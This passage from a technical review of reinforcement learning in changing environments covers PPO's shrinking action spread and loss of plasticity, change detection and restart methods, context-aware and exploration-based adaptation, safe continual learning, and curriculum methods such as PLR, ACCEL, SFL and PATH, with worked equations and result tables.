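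For an action one standard deviation above the mean, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is $1/\sigma$, which is 1 if $\sigma = 1$ and 10 if $\sigma = 0.1$. The gradient for each of the network's weights is this derivative times the sensitivity of $\mu$ to that weight, so it also grows as $1/\sigma$ unless another factor shrinks.

The curvature grows faster. PPO's unclipped objective for one sample is the probability ratio $\rho$ times the estimated advantage $\hat{A}$. When the new policy equals the old one, so that $\rho = 1$, its second derivative with respect to the mean is

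$$\frac{\partial^2 (\rho \hat{A})}{\partial \mu^2} = \hat{A}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln\pi}{\partial \mu}\right)^2 + \frac{\partial^2 \ln\pi}{\partial \mu^2}\right] = \hat{A}\,\frac{\xi^2 - 1}{\sigma^2}$$

When $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, this curvature becomes 100 times as large. The curvature with respect to the network's weights also has a term that grows only as $1/\sigma$, so the $1/\sigma^2$ term dominates for small $\sigma$. A learning rate that was safe early in training can then be too large.

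Clipping makes adaptation slower as $\sigma$ shrinks. Suppose a good action is one standard deviation from the mean. With a clip setting of 0.2, each batch moves the mean about $0.2\sigma$ towards that action before clipping removes the incentive to move further. If a new floor required the mean torque to move by 1, that would take roughly 5 batches at $\sigma = 1$ and 50 at $\sigma = 0.1$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the new optimum would also be ten standard deviations away, so the robot would rarely try actions near it.

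Whether gradients must grow as $\sigma$ shrinks depends on the advantages. In a smooth task, actions close to the mean differ little in value, so true advantages shrink roughly in proportion to $\sigma$ and cancel the factor $1/\sigma$. Errors in the estimated advantages need not shrink, so the noise in the gradient can still grow. The bound in the preprint's theorem grows as $1/\sigma$ only if $\kappa$, a constant that reflects the size of the advantages, doesn't approach zero.

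Grieco and colleagues therefore measured $\kappa$ while training a simulated robot arm and found that it neither collapsed nor exploded. In runs with 30 seeds, they also reset $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 training iterations and tracked how gradients and curvature responded. On average, the gradient norm scaled as $\sigma^{-1.24}$ and the largest curvature as $\sigma^{-2.20}$, close to the predicted powers of −1 and −2. But the fitted curvature at $\sigma = 1$ also rose from about 2.8 in the first cycle to 25 in the tenth, so something other than $\sigma$ was also increasing the curvature.

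### Matching the spread of actions

When Grieco and colleagues repeated the Slippery Ant experiment with 100 seeds, standard PPO's reward and $\sigma$ collapsed together. L2 regularisation kept $\sigma$ much higher, with or without continual backpropagation. The experiment used no bonus for random actions, so nothing in PPO's objective directly opposed the shrinkage. L2 regularisation may have opposed it by accident. If the code stores $\ln \sigma$ as an ordinary weight, as many implementations do, the penalty pulls $\ln \sigma$ towards 0 and so $\sigma$ towards 1.

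To test whether $\sigma$ was responsible, they trained standard PPO while forcing $\sigma$ to follow the path it had taken under L2 regularisation. This agent had no weight penalty and no tuned optimiser, but it earned a reward comparable to the L2 agent's. Keeping $\sigma$ high was therefore enough to prevent the collapse on this benchmark.

A second experiment kept standard PPO's shrinking $\sigma$ but reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The agent no longer collapsed, which supports the argument about curvature, but it did not regain the ability to adapt, and its reward stayed just above 2,000 while other methods reached about 4,000. The experiment cannot show whether narrow exploration or the tiny learning rate limited the reward, since at $\sigma = 0.1$ the learning rate is 1% of its initial value.

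The differences in $\sigma$ also affect comparisons between the remedies, because Dohare and colleagues scored policies with random noise still in their actions. The reward includes a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the robot's squared actions, so noise on eight joints lowers the reward by an average of $0.5 \times 8\sigma^2 = 4\sigma^2$ per step if the simulator doesn't limit the actions. At $\sigma = 0.5$, that is 1 per step, or 1,000 over a full episode.

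Grieco and colleagues removed this effect by testing the final policies using only the mean action. PPO with L2 regularisation and PPO with the matched $\sigma$ performed equally well. Continual backpropagation's average reward was 20% lower, although it had outperformed L2 regularisation in the original study. This comparison is more relevant to a robot that will act without random exploration, but the reward with random actions still matters for an agent that keeps learning and has to explore while it works.

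The matched experiment shows that a high $\sigma$ can replace L2 regularisation on Slippery Ant. It doesn't show that L2 regularisation works only by raising $\sigma$, so it doesn't establish Grieco and colleagues' conclusion that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain why the remedies work. A test of that would combine L2 regularisation with standard PPO's shrinking $\sigma$. If the agent still adapted, L2 regularisation must also help in some other way. The 20% deficit of continual backpropagation is also hard to explain by $\sigma$ alone, since that method kept $\sigma$ high too.

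### A test on a robot arm

In a further experiment, Grieco and colleagues trained policies in simulation to move the hand of a seven-joint robot arm to a target position and orientation. They then locked the joint at the base and continued training for 500 iterations. They reset $\sigma$ to 1 in one group of policies when the joint locked. The others had a bonus weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01 for random actions. Over 30 seeds in simulation, a larger $\sigma$ gave a strong advantage, whether it came from the reset or a stronger bonus.

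For the test on a real arm, they chose the seed from each method with the median reward in simulation after 100 iterations, and gave each policy the same 50 targets. The score depends on the final position and orientation errors and can be at most 0.1. The policy with the reset averaged 0.045, and the other three averaged between −0.009 and −0.013.

The reported p-values are below $10^{-16}$, but they apply only to these four policies. Testing on fifty targets gives a good estimate of one policy's performance but doesn't measure how much a policy trained with another seed would differ. The simulation results are better evidence for the method, and the real-arm results mainly confirm that the difference between these policies carries over to hardware.

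Neither test establishes that the arm's network had lost plasticity. Faster learning after resetting $\sigma$ shows that wider exploration helps an already trained policy adjust to a locked joint. Showing a loss of plasticity would require comparing the network with a new one trained on the locked arm for the same number of iterations.

### Losses without a standard deviation

Shrinking $\sigma$ cannot be a general explanation of plasticity loss or of why the remedies work, even if it accounts for most of the collapse on Slippery Ant. PPO also lost plasticity on the mazes, CoinRun and Montezuma's Revenge, where actions are discrete and the policies have no $\sigma$, and regenerative methods reduced the problem there. Plasticity loss also occurs in the supervised image tasks, which involve no actions.

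A discrete policy can also become too certain, but its gradients behave differently. With two actions, the network produces a score for each, and the probabilities depend on the difference between the scores. If the first action has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, and the derivative of the other action's log-probability with respect to the same score is $-p$. The average squared derivative is

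$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. This gradient shrinks as a discrete policy becomes more certain, whereas the gradient of a continuous policy grows as $\sigma$ falls. The argument about exploding gradients and curvature therefore does not apply to discrete policies.

Limited exploration partly explains why PPO can lose the ability to adapt. A policy that takes one action 99% of the time rarely discovers that another has become better, and its gradients are mostly small. This could contribute to the failure after the colour swap, where a bonus for unfamiliar observations restored learning. But limited exploration cannot explain the decline on the image tasks, where the network received all the data it needed. Researchers could separate the effects of limited exploration from a network's reduced ability to learn by training an old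 network and a new one on the same reinforcement-learning experience, collected by a third agent that explores widely. If the old network learned just as well, narrow behaviour would explain its earlier failure.

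## Can an agent detect a change and adjust to it?

An agent that keeps training adapts to a change only as fast as its ordinary updates allow. It may adapt faster if it responds specifically to the change. For example, it can restart its learning, work out which conditions it now faces, forecast the next ones, or explore more widely until its predictions are accurate again. Some experimenters tell the agent when the environment changes, and others leave it to find out. If the agent was told, a good result doesn't show that it could have detected the changes.

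### False alarms and delays

A change-point test looks for the moment when a series of measurements stops following its old distribution. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a classical test of this kind, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Suppose, as in the two-route example, that a robot slips on 2% of its steps in normal conditions and on 10% after a change. After each step, CUSUM compares how likely the outcome $x_t$ (a slip or a safe step) is under the two conditions:

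$$W_t = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_t)}\right)$$

A slip adds $\ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61$ to the score and a safe step adds $\ln(0.90/0.98) = -0.085$, so one slip outweighs about 19 safe steps. Scaled to whole numbers, the score rises by 19 after a slip and falls by 1 after a safe step, but never below zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. A threshold of 20 requires two slips at most 19 steps apart, and higher thresholds usually require more slips. The table gives averages, assuming the score is at zero when the change occurs.

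| Threshold | Steps between false alarms | Steps from change to alarm | Slips from change to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 207 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 38 | 766 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 57 | about 4,100 | 53 | 5.3 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 57 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and the delay about 2.5 times longer. During the delay, the robot loses 0.11 in reward per trip because it keeps taking the short route. After a false alarm, it loses 0.20 per trip until it returns to that route. The best threshold therefore depends on how often the surface changes. Switching to the safe route can also hide later changes, because the robot then collects no evidence about the short route and won't notice when the surface recovers.

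These figures assume that the designer knows both slip rates. A learning agent usually doesn't have such numbers, and its rewards also shift because its own policy is changing. Model-Based Changepoint Detection (MBCD) therefore trains a model to predict the next state and starts a new policy when the predictions become poor. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) tested MBCD on simulated control tasks with changing wind, without giving it the times of the changes. In some experiments, MBCD started from three to seven policies, depending only on the random seed. On one smoothly varying signal, a slight increase in sensitivity produced 34 change points with no sensible pattern.

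### Restarting the learning process

Restart methods discard old knowledge when it may be out of date. Theorists judge them by dynamic regret, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode's conditions. Over $M$ episodes,

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big[V_m^{*} - V_m^{\pi}\big]$$

If the best policy would earn 0.9 per episode for 100 episodes and 0.7 for the next 100, an agent that earns 0.6 throughout has a dynamic regret of $30 + 10 = 40$.

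No agent can keep up with an environment that changes completely in every episode, so the guarantees depend on the total amount of change, which theorists call the variation budget. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define it for episodes of $H$ steps by adding up the largest changes in reward and in next-state probabilities from each episode to the next:

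$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\max_{s,a}\big|r_h^{m}(s,a) - r_h^{m+1}(s,a)\big| + \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_h^{m}(s' \mid s,a) - P_h^{m+1}(s' \mid s,a)\big|\Big)$$

Suppose one abrupt change redirects at least one action at every step of a five-step episode to a completely different state. Each step then adds 2, so the change uses 10 units of the budget.

Nonaka and colleagues set out to improve RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated future reward for every state, action and step. Each estimate starts at the highest possible value, and experience can only lower it. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tries an action until the evidence favours another. If a bad action becomes good after a change, its estimate cannot rise, so the algorithm resets the whole table at fixed intervals. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps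 in total, the guarantee limits dynamic regret, up to constants and logarithms, to

$$S^{1/3} A^{1/3} \Delta^{1/3} H\, T^{2/3}$$

For a fixed budget, the regret per step shrinks as the run gets longer. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the bound, which then does not guarantee that the agent ever catches up with the changes.

One of Nonaka and colleagues' test environments has five states, five actions, five-step episodes and 50,000 steps. With a budget of 10, the expression comes to about 42,700, while the highest conceivable total reward is 50,000. RestartQ-UCB's formula for the number of learning periods gives

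$$\left(\frac{\Delta^2\, T}{S A H^2}\right)^{1/3} = \left(\frac{100 \times 50{,}000}{625}\right)^{1/3} = 20$$

The agent would therefore learn from nothing 20 times, even if the whole budget went on one abrupt change.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to deep PPO. A simulated running robot observes 17 continuous numbers, and dividing each into only ten ranges would already give $10^{17}$ states. The proof also depends on the table. Each update changes one entry without disturbing the others, and a reset puts every estimate back above its true value, which makes the agent try everything again. In PPO's networks, an update for one state changes the output for others, and new random weights don't make untried actions look attractive. A restart would also throw away skills that are still useful, such as keeping balance. (Resets that restore plasticity serve another purpose: they make the network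 easier to train.)

Nonaka and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with a rule based on reward. The agent records how much reward it earned while it was first learning ($r_L$), how much it earned at its best ($r_B$) and how much it earns now ($r_C$), all over windows of the same length. With $n$ windows left in the run, it restarts if

$$n\, r_C < r_L + (n-1)\, r_B$$

Suppose an agent earns $r_L = 40$ in the window it spends relearning, $r_B = 100$ per window afterwards, and $r_C = 90$ per window if it carries on without restarting. The agent earns 60 less than $r_B$ while relearning, then 10 more per window than if it had carried on. Restarting therefore earns more in total only if more than six windows remain, including the one spent relearning. The agent isn't told when changes occur, but it is given the length of the run.

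They combined this rule with partial restarts, which raise each estimate only as far as the variation budget requires, so the agent also needs to know the budget. In five trials per environment, the combination reduced dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 45% in a task with abrupt changes and hard-to-find rewards. Another variant, which adjusts only selected entries and builds on a faster learning algorithm, reduced regret by 91% in that task but drifted away from the best policy in longer runs. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that a reward-based rule misses any change that doesn't lower the agent's reward, such as the opening of a shortcut. The rule can also overestimate the benefit of a restart when a change makes the task harder for every policy, because the old best reward may no longer be attainable.

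### Using the current context

Restarting is wasteful if old conditions return. Hamadanian and colleagues developed Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO) for agents that can observe the context, such as the wind, but tend to forget how to act in one context while training in another. LCPO receives no context labels or change times, and it doesn't have to infer anything hidden.

The agent collects a batch of new experience and adds it to a small random sample of past experience. From this store, LCPO selects experiences whose context differs from the current one by more than a set distance. It then improves the policy on the new batch, but limits how much the action probabilities may change in the selected situations. It uses the old data only to limit these changes, not to learn which actions are good.

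Hamadanian and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of nine cells whose central cell sometimes contains a trap. The agent loses 3 points on the shortest path, which crosses the centre, and 5 on the safe detour. It can see whether the trap is there. They began training without the trap, added it after 4,000 rounds and removed it after 16,000. A2C, the simpler relative of PPO, quickly forgot the short path and needed about 2,000 rounds to relearn it once the trap was gone, while LCPO returned to it almost at once.

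Another test of LCPO used recorded workloads from a production web cluster. The agent had to limit the delays caused by unusually slow requests. The table gives the delay (lower is better), with ten seeds per method. The LCPO figures cover three settings of the distance at which two contexts count as different.

| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
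| A2C | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| MBCD | 1,701 ± 112 | 678 ± 38 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 1,854 ± 245 | 644 ± 27 |
| Best policy trained on all contexts in advance | 984 | 509 |

LCPO clearly led on the first workload. On the second, its results overlapped with A2C's, so preventing forgetting may matter less there. The distance setting made little difference, even though the number of experiences counted as different was almost 27 times higher at the loosest setting than at the strictest. In the wind tasks, LCPO also maintained its performance when it stored only 500 experiences from runs of 8 to 20 million steps. None of this helps an agent that cannot measure the wind, which has to infer the context from the effects of its actions, either implicitly through memory or with an explicit estimate.

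### Forecasting the next context

FORL (Forecasting in Non-stationary Offline RL), which Ada and colleagues developed for unknown sensor offsets, combines an explicit estimate with a forecast. The policy is trained on recorded data without offsets and then stays frozen. The method assumes that the offset can change only between episodes and that the agent receives the true past offsets after every $P$ episodes, as it might if a technician recorded the error at each recalibration.

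Before each block of episodes, a general-purpose forecasting model predicts the coming offsets from the past ones. During the first steps of an episode, the agent simply subtracts the average forecast from its readings. After that, it also uses its own movements, because a constant offset $b$ cancels when it compares two readings:

$$o_t - o_{t-1} = (s_t + b) - (s_{t-1} + b) = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

A second model learned from the recorded data which positions are consistent with a given sequence of actions and movements. If a robot in a maze moves north for three cells and then hits a wall, it must have a wall directly to its north and three free cells to its south. Several places may fit this description, so the model outputs a set of candidates. FORL then combines these candidates with the positions implied by the forecasts by finding the closest match in each coordinate.

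Suppose the candidates are rows 2 and 7, the true row is 7, and the sensor reads 9. If the forecast offset is 3, the reading implies row 6, so the agent picks row 7, the nearer candidate, and corrects the forecast's one-row error. If the forecast offset is 5, the reading implies row 4, so the agent picks row 2 and is five rows off. The forecast therefore only has to be accurate enough to pick out the right candidate.

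Ada and colleagues report that FORL consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with on standard tasks with offsets taken from real time series. These results show how well an agent can correct its readings when it regularly learns the true past offsets. A forecast of friction would be harder to use. A frozen policy can act on a position that FORL has corrected, but it can use a friction forecast only if friction was one of its inputs in training. If the dynamics changed, the same actions would also produce different movements, so the candidate model would mislead the agent.

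### Exploring more when the environment drifts

An agent can also respond to change without identifying it. After the colour swap in Jelly Bean World, a bonus for unfamiliar observations restored PPO's learning. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, instead adjust how random the whole policy is. PPO's usual bonus for randomness, or entropy, has a fixed weight $\lambda$. A low weight slows recovery after a change, and a high one wastes reward when nothing changes. In a simplified learning problem, they show that each update contributes at most

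$$C_1\,\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\,\lambda$$

to dynamic regret, where $\xi$ measures how far the best policy has moved and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The sum is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{C_1\xi/C_2}$, so four times as much drift calls for twice the weight.

Adaptive Entropy Scheduling (AES) uses the critic's prediction errors as a substitute for $\xi$, which the agent cannot observe. At each update, it takes the 90th percentile of the errors in the batch, smooths this value over time and uses the result to set the weight. AES is not given the times at which changes occur and does not estimate them.

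Wang and colleagues tested AES with PPO and three other algorithms on 12 tasks, from a toy navigation problem to a simulated robot hand. They measured how long each agent took to return to its earlier performance after abrupt changes. AES shortened PPO's recovery time on every task, on average from 12.12% to 8.43% of all training steps. In a run of 10 million steps, PPO with AES would still spend a total of 843,000 steps recovering.

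Some of the benefit of AES is probably unrelated to changes in the environment. Wang and colleagues tested agents on five simulated walking and running tasks and measured their reward over the whole of training, scaled so that Soft Actor-Critic in an unchanging environment scored 1. AES raised PPO's score from 0.88 to 0.94 when nothing changed, but only from 0.66 to 0.69 with abrupt changes. Abrupt changes therefore lowered PPO's score by 27% with AES and by 25% without it. AES helped much more with a mixture of abrupt and gradual changes, raising the score from 0.57 to 0.77.

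The critic's errors are also an unreliable sign of change. A hidden current keeps them large even if the odds never change, which would keep exploration high for no benefit. The errors may also barely rise after a real change, as with the robot on ice. Nor does the theory establish how well AES should work with deep PPO. Its result for reinforcement learning covers small state spaces and leaves the errors of learned values as an extra term. The proof also ties the learning rate to the entropy weight and requires that the rate never fall, whereas AES is meant to lower the weight when little is changing.

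Evidential PPO (EPPO) directs exploration towards actions whose consequences are uncertain. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the critic four outputs instead of one. The output $\omega$ is the predicted value, and the other three, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine its variance:

$$\text{variance} = \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{chance in the environment}} + \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{limited knowledge}}$$

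With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 8$, chance contributes 4. Limited knowledge contributes 1 if $\nu = 4$ and 4 if $\nu = 1$, so $\nu$ acts like a count of relevant observations. EPPO uses this uncertainty to calculate the standard deviation of the advantage, then adds $\kappa$ times that standard deviation as a bonus. If $\kappa = 0.05$, an action with an estimated advantage of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 5 gets 0.65, which ranks it above an action with an advantage of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, which gets 0.55. After a change, the critic's uncertainty should rise, which would increase exploration where its predictions no longer hold.

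Akgül and colleagues tested EPPO on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated two-legged runner, with 15 seeds. Conditions changed every 500,000 steps, and the agents received no signal of the change. In one set of tests, friction rose or fell in steps between 0.5 and 4.0. In the other, selected joints gradually lost all their strength and then regained it. The table gives the average reward at the end of each condition. PFO is a version of PPO that also limits changes to the network's internal features. The two versions of the bonus differ in how they combine uncertainties along the path.

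| Method | Changing friction | Weakening joints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,475 | 2,310 |
| PFO | 2,371 | 2,376 |
| EPPO without the bonus | 2,790 | 2,881 |
| EPPO with the bonus, correlated estimates | 3,120 | 3,039 |
| EPPO with the bonus, independent estimates | 3,053 | 3,074 |

The new critic alone accounts for about half of the gain with changing friction and three-quarters or more with weakening joints. The evidence for the bonus is weaker, because Akgül and colleagues chose $\kappa$ separately for each sequence of changes, using three extra seeds. A designer who doesn't know what changes to expect couldn't do this. When both back legs of the four-legged robot weakened, the bonus reduced the reward from 2,533 to 2,400 or 2,327.

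Akgül and colleagues attribute the gains to preserved plasticity and better exploration, but they didn't compare the trained networks with new ones or check whether the critic's uncertainty was accurate. The new critic also has a different loss, which grows only logarithmically for large errors, so a few extreme returns affect it less than they would an ordinary critic. This alone could make training more stable. The comparison also leaves out L2 regularisation, a simpler remedy that largely preserved PPO's ability to adapt in the Slippery Ant experiment.

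### Safety limits during adaptation

An agent that eventually recovers may still do damage while it adapts. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulated robots that had to respect a safety limit while conditions changed. A two-legged runner lost and regained legs but had to stay below a fixed speed throughout. A robot arm had to switch between closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. Coursey and colleagues assumed the agents knew exactly when the task changed. The limits were soft, so the agents were penalised for breaking them but could continue.

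Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) includes the safety limit in each policy update. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old skills by penalising changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues' method, Safe EWC, adds EWC to PPO and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: safety cost |
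|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Remembering old tasks didn't make PPO safe, because its reward never included safety. Safe EWC did well on the runner but rarely completed the arm's tasks. The arm's safety costs also varied widely between runs and tasks. PPO's standard deviation was about 246,000, so small differences in these costs mean little.

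In one variant, Coursey and colleagues added the safety penalty to the loss instead of the reward. The variant's reported reward, forgetting and cost are identical to those of PPO with EWC, down to the standard deviations. They suggest that it failed because the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but a likelier explanation is that a recorded cost is constant with respect to the network's weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

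Violations tended to rise at the start of a new task, although the limit stayed the same. CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when it later returned to the button. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but only with a low success rate. Knowing when a change happened was therefore not enough to keep the agents within the limit while they adapted.

An agent that also has to detect the change from its own failures is worse off, because it can't start relearning until it has failed enough times to detect the change. In the CUSUM example, this took at least two slips at the most sensitive threshold and more than five on average at the strictest. That may be acceptable for a simulated robot that can fall without damage, but not for a real one that could break on its first fall. Where failures could do serious damage, the agent needs evidence that doesn't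 depend on them, such as a direct measurement of the surface or a cautious test step that is harmless even if the surface has changed.

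## Does curriculum learning make policies more robust?

An agent has less need to detect a change and relearn if its training already covered the new conditions. But training time is limited, and an agent learns little from the many environments it has already mastered or can't yet make progress in. Curriculum learning is meant to use the time better by choosing the order or mix of training environments.

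### Fixed lessons, random levels and adaptive curricula

In this research area, a level is a single training environment, such as a maze, a stretch of terrain or a gravity setting. Suppose a robot has to learn to walk at any friction from 0.1 to 1.0. A designer could write a fixed series of lessons that starts at 1.0 and lowers the friction by 0.1 every million training steps, but would need to know what makes the task harder and how long each lesson should last. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that hand-made curricula take time and expert knowledge to build and don't adapt to the agent's progress.

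Domain randomisation has no order. It draws the friction at random from a fixed range for every episode, which trains the policy to maximise its average return over all levels $\ell$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim p(\ell)}\big[J_\ell(\pi)\big]$$

If only 2% of the sampled surfaces are very slippery, the robot gets 2% of its practice episodes on them. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, failing on all of these surfaces lowers the average return by at most 0.02.

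An adaptive curriculum changes the mix according to the agent's results. If the robot never falls above 0.6 and always falls below 0.3, the curriculum can concentrate on the values in between. Much of this work belongs to unsupervised environment design, which treats training as a game between the agent and a teacher that picks the levels. A teacher that simply minimised the agent's reward would choose frictionless ice, on which no policy can walk. The usual teacher therefore maximises regret, which is zero both on an impossible level and on one the agent plays perfectly. If the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the agent has a policy that solves

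$$\min_\pi \max_\ell \big[J_\ell(\pi^*_\ell) - J_\ell(\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi^*_\ell$ is the best policy for level $\ell$. This limits the policy's regret on every level in the training set, but guarantees nothing outside it. Since the best possible return on a level is rarely known, practical algorithms use substitutes for regret.

### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) stores levels the agent has already played. Before each episode, it either draws a new random level or, with a set probability, replays a stored one. After the episode, it scores the level by estimating how much the agent could still learn there. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the original score as the average size of the critic's errors during the agent's last episode on the level.

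*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) sets the probability of replaying each stored level by mixing two distributions,

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-w)\,P_{\text{score}} + w\,P_{\text{stale}}$$

where $P_{\text{score}}$ favours high scores and $P_{\text{stale}}$ favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time. Suppose the store holds three levels and $P_{\text{score}}$ is proportional to 1 divided by the level's rank, which gives 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If the agent last played them 0, 1 and 9 episodes ago, $P_{\text{stale}}$ is 0, 0.1 and 0.9. With $w = 0.3$, the replay probabilities are 0.38, 0.22 and 0.40. The level with the lowest score is now the most likely choice, because its score may be out of date.

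The original PLR has no robustness guarantee. A later version, robust PLR, scores levels by estimated regret and updates the policy only on replayed levels. It scores new levels without training on them. In theory, this version reaches the minimax-regret policy if the game settles at an equilibrium.

ACCEL, described in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds editing to this procedure. When ACCEL draws a new level, the agent plays it without learning, and the level enters the store if its estimated regret is high enough. When ACCEL replays a stored level, the agent trains on it. ACCEL then makes a small random change to the level, such as adding a wall to a maze, and evaluates the edited level in the same way. Over many rounds, an empty room can turn into a complicated maze, as long as the estimated regret is high at each stage.

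### Scoring levels by success rate

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) replaces estimated regret with a simpler measure. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, developed it for tasks that the agent either solves or fails. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

A level that the agent solves half the time scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the maximum. A level it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it never solves scores 0. The success rate $p$ reflects how often the agent has a success to learn from, and $1-p$ reflects how much it can still improve.

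In PPO, the score is also the critic's average squared error when success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the critic correctly predicts the success rate $p$. A success exceeds the prediction by $1-p$ and a failure falls short by $p$, so the average is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. On a level that the agent always or never solves, every outcome matches the prediction, so the estimated advantages are zero and PPO has nothing to learn from.

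With its default settings, SFL first runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability. It then trains for 50 rounds, drawing half of the levels in each round from this selection and half at random, before making a new selection. Each selection takes 10 million simulator steps, which is practical in the very fast simulators that Rutherford and colleagues used but would add substantial time in a slow one.

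Rutherford and colleagues developed SFL after finding that two common substitutes for regret work poorly. Positive value loss (PVL) averages PPO's estimated advantages over an episode, counting negative ones as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) averages the difference between the best return the agent has achieved on a level and the critic's prediction. Both depend on the critic, which may not be able to tell levels apart when the agent sees little of its surroundings.

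Suppose each episode consists of a single decision, a perfect policy would solve every level, and the critic predicts 0.6 everywhere because it can't tell which level the agent is on. The scores are then:

| Agent's success rate | True regret | Learnability | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

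PVL is highest for the level the agent has already mastered. If the critic predicted the correct success rate for each level, PVL would equal $p(1-p)$ exactly, so the critic's errors alone cause the difference in this example. However, learnability is zero for every level the agent never solves, even if a better policy could solve it.

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulated task in which a robot navigates by laser distance readings. They used a policy trained by PLR to score 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that it often gave solved levels high priority. Selecting levels by true regret worked well in small tasks where they could calculate it, so the problem lies in the estimates and not in using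 regret.

SFL outperformed domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL on four sets of tasks, including single-robot and multi-robot JaxNav. In multi-robot JaxNav, the existing adaptive methods did not beat domain randomisation. These results come from five or ten seeds per task.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested each policy on its own worst levels. They ran the policy ten times on each of 10,000 random but solvable levels, selected the worst few per cent, and ran it on those levels again. They needed the second run because some levels score badly in the first through bad luck. If a policy solved every level 90% of the time, its success rate on the worst 1% of levels would be about 58% in the first run, by chance alone, and about 90% in the second. SFL did significantly better than the other methods on this test too.

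### Evidence from mazes and rough terrain

The strongest recent results for curricula come from PATH, a method that relies on a known order of difficulty (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*). The designer specifies which changes make a level harder. In the paper's mazes, built in the MiniGrid simulator, the change is to add one to five blocks.

PATH follows many paths at once, each starting from an empty room. It trains the agent with PPO on a random sample of the paths' current mazes. When the agent's average return in a maze reaches 0.7, PATH moves that path on to a harder version of the maze. If the agent doesn't reach 0.7 within 25 rounds of training, PATH drops the path and starts a new one. After enough paths have ended, a second phase begins, in which PATH chooses levels by PVL and explores more of the harder versions of levels the agent has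 just mastered.

Liu and Chen trained five policies per method for 20,000 updates and ran each one 100 times on ten hand-designed layouts. They also tested the policies on 1,000 random layouts. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Test | Domain randomisation | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRoomsFewerDoors | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Labyrinth | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
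| Labyrinth2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Maze2 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of all ten layouts | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Random layouts | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The methods perform almost equally well on random layouts. Curriculum training helps on the hand-designed layouts, which contain long corridors and narrow passages that randomly placed blocks rarely form.

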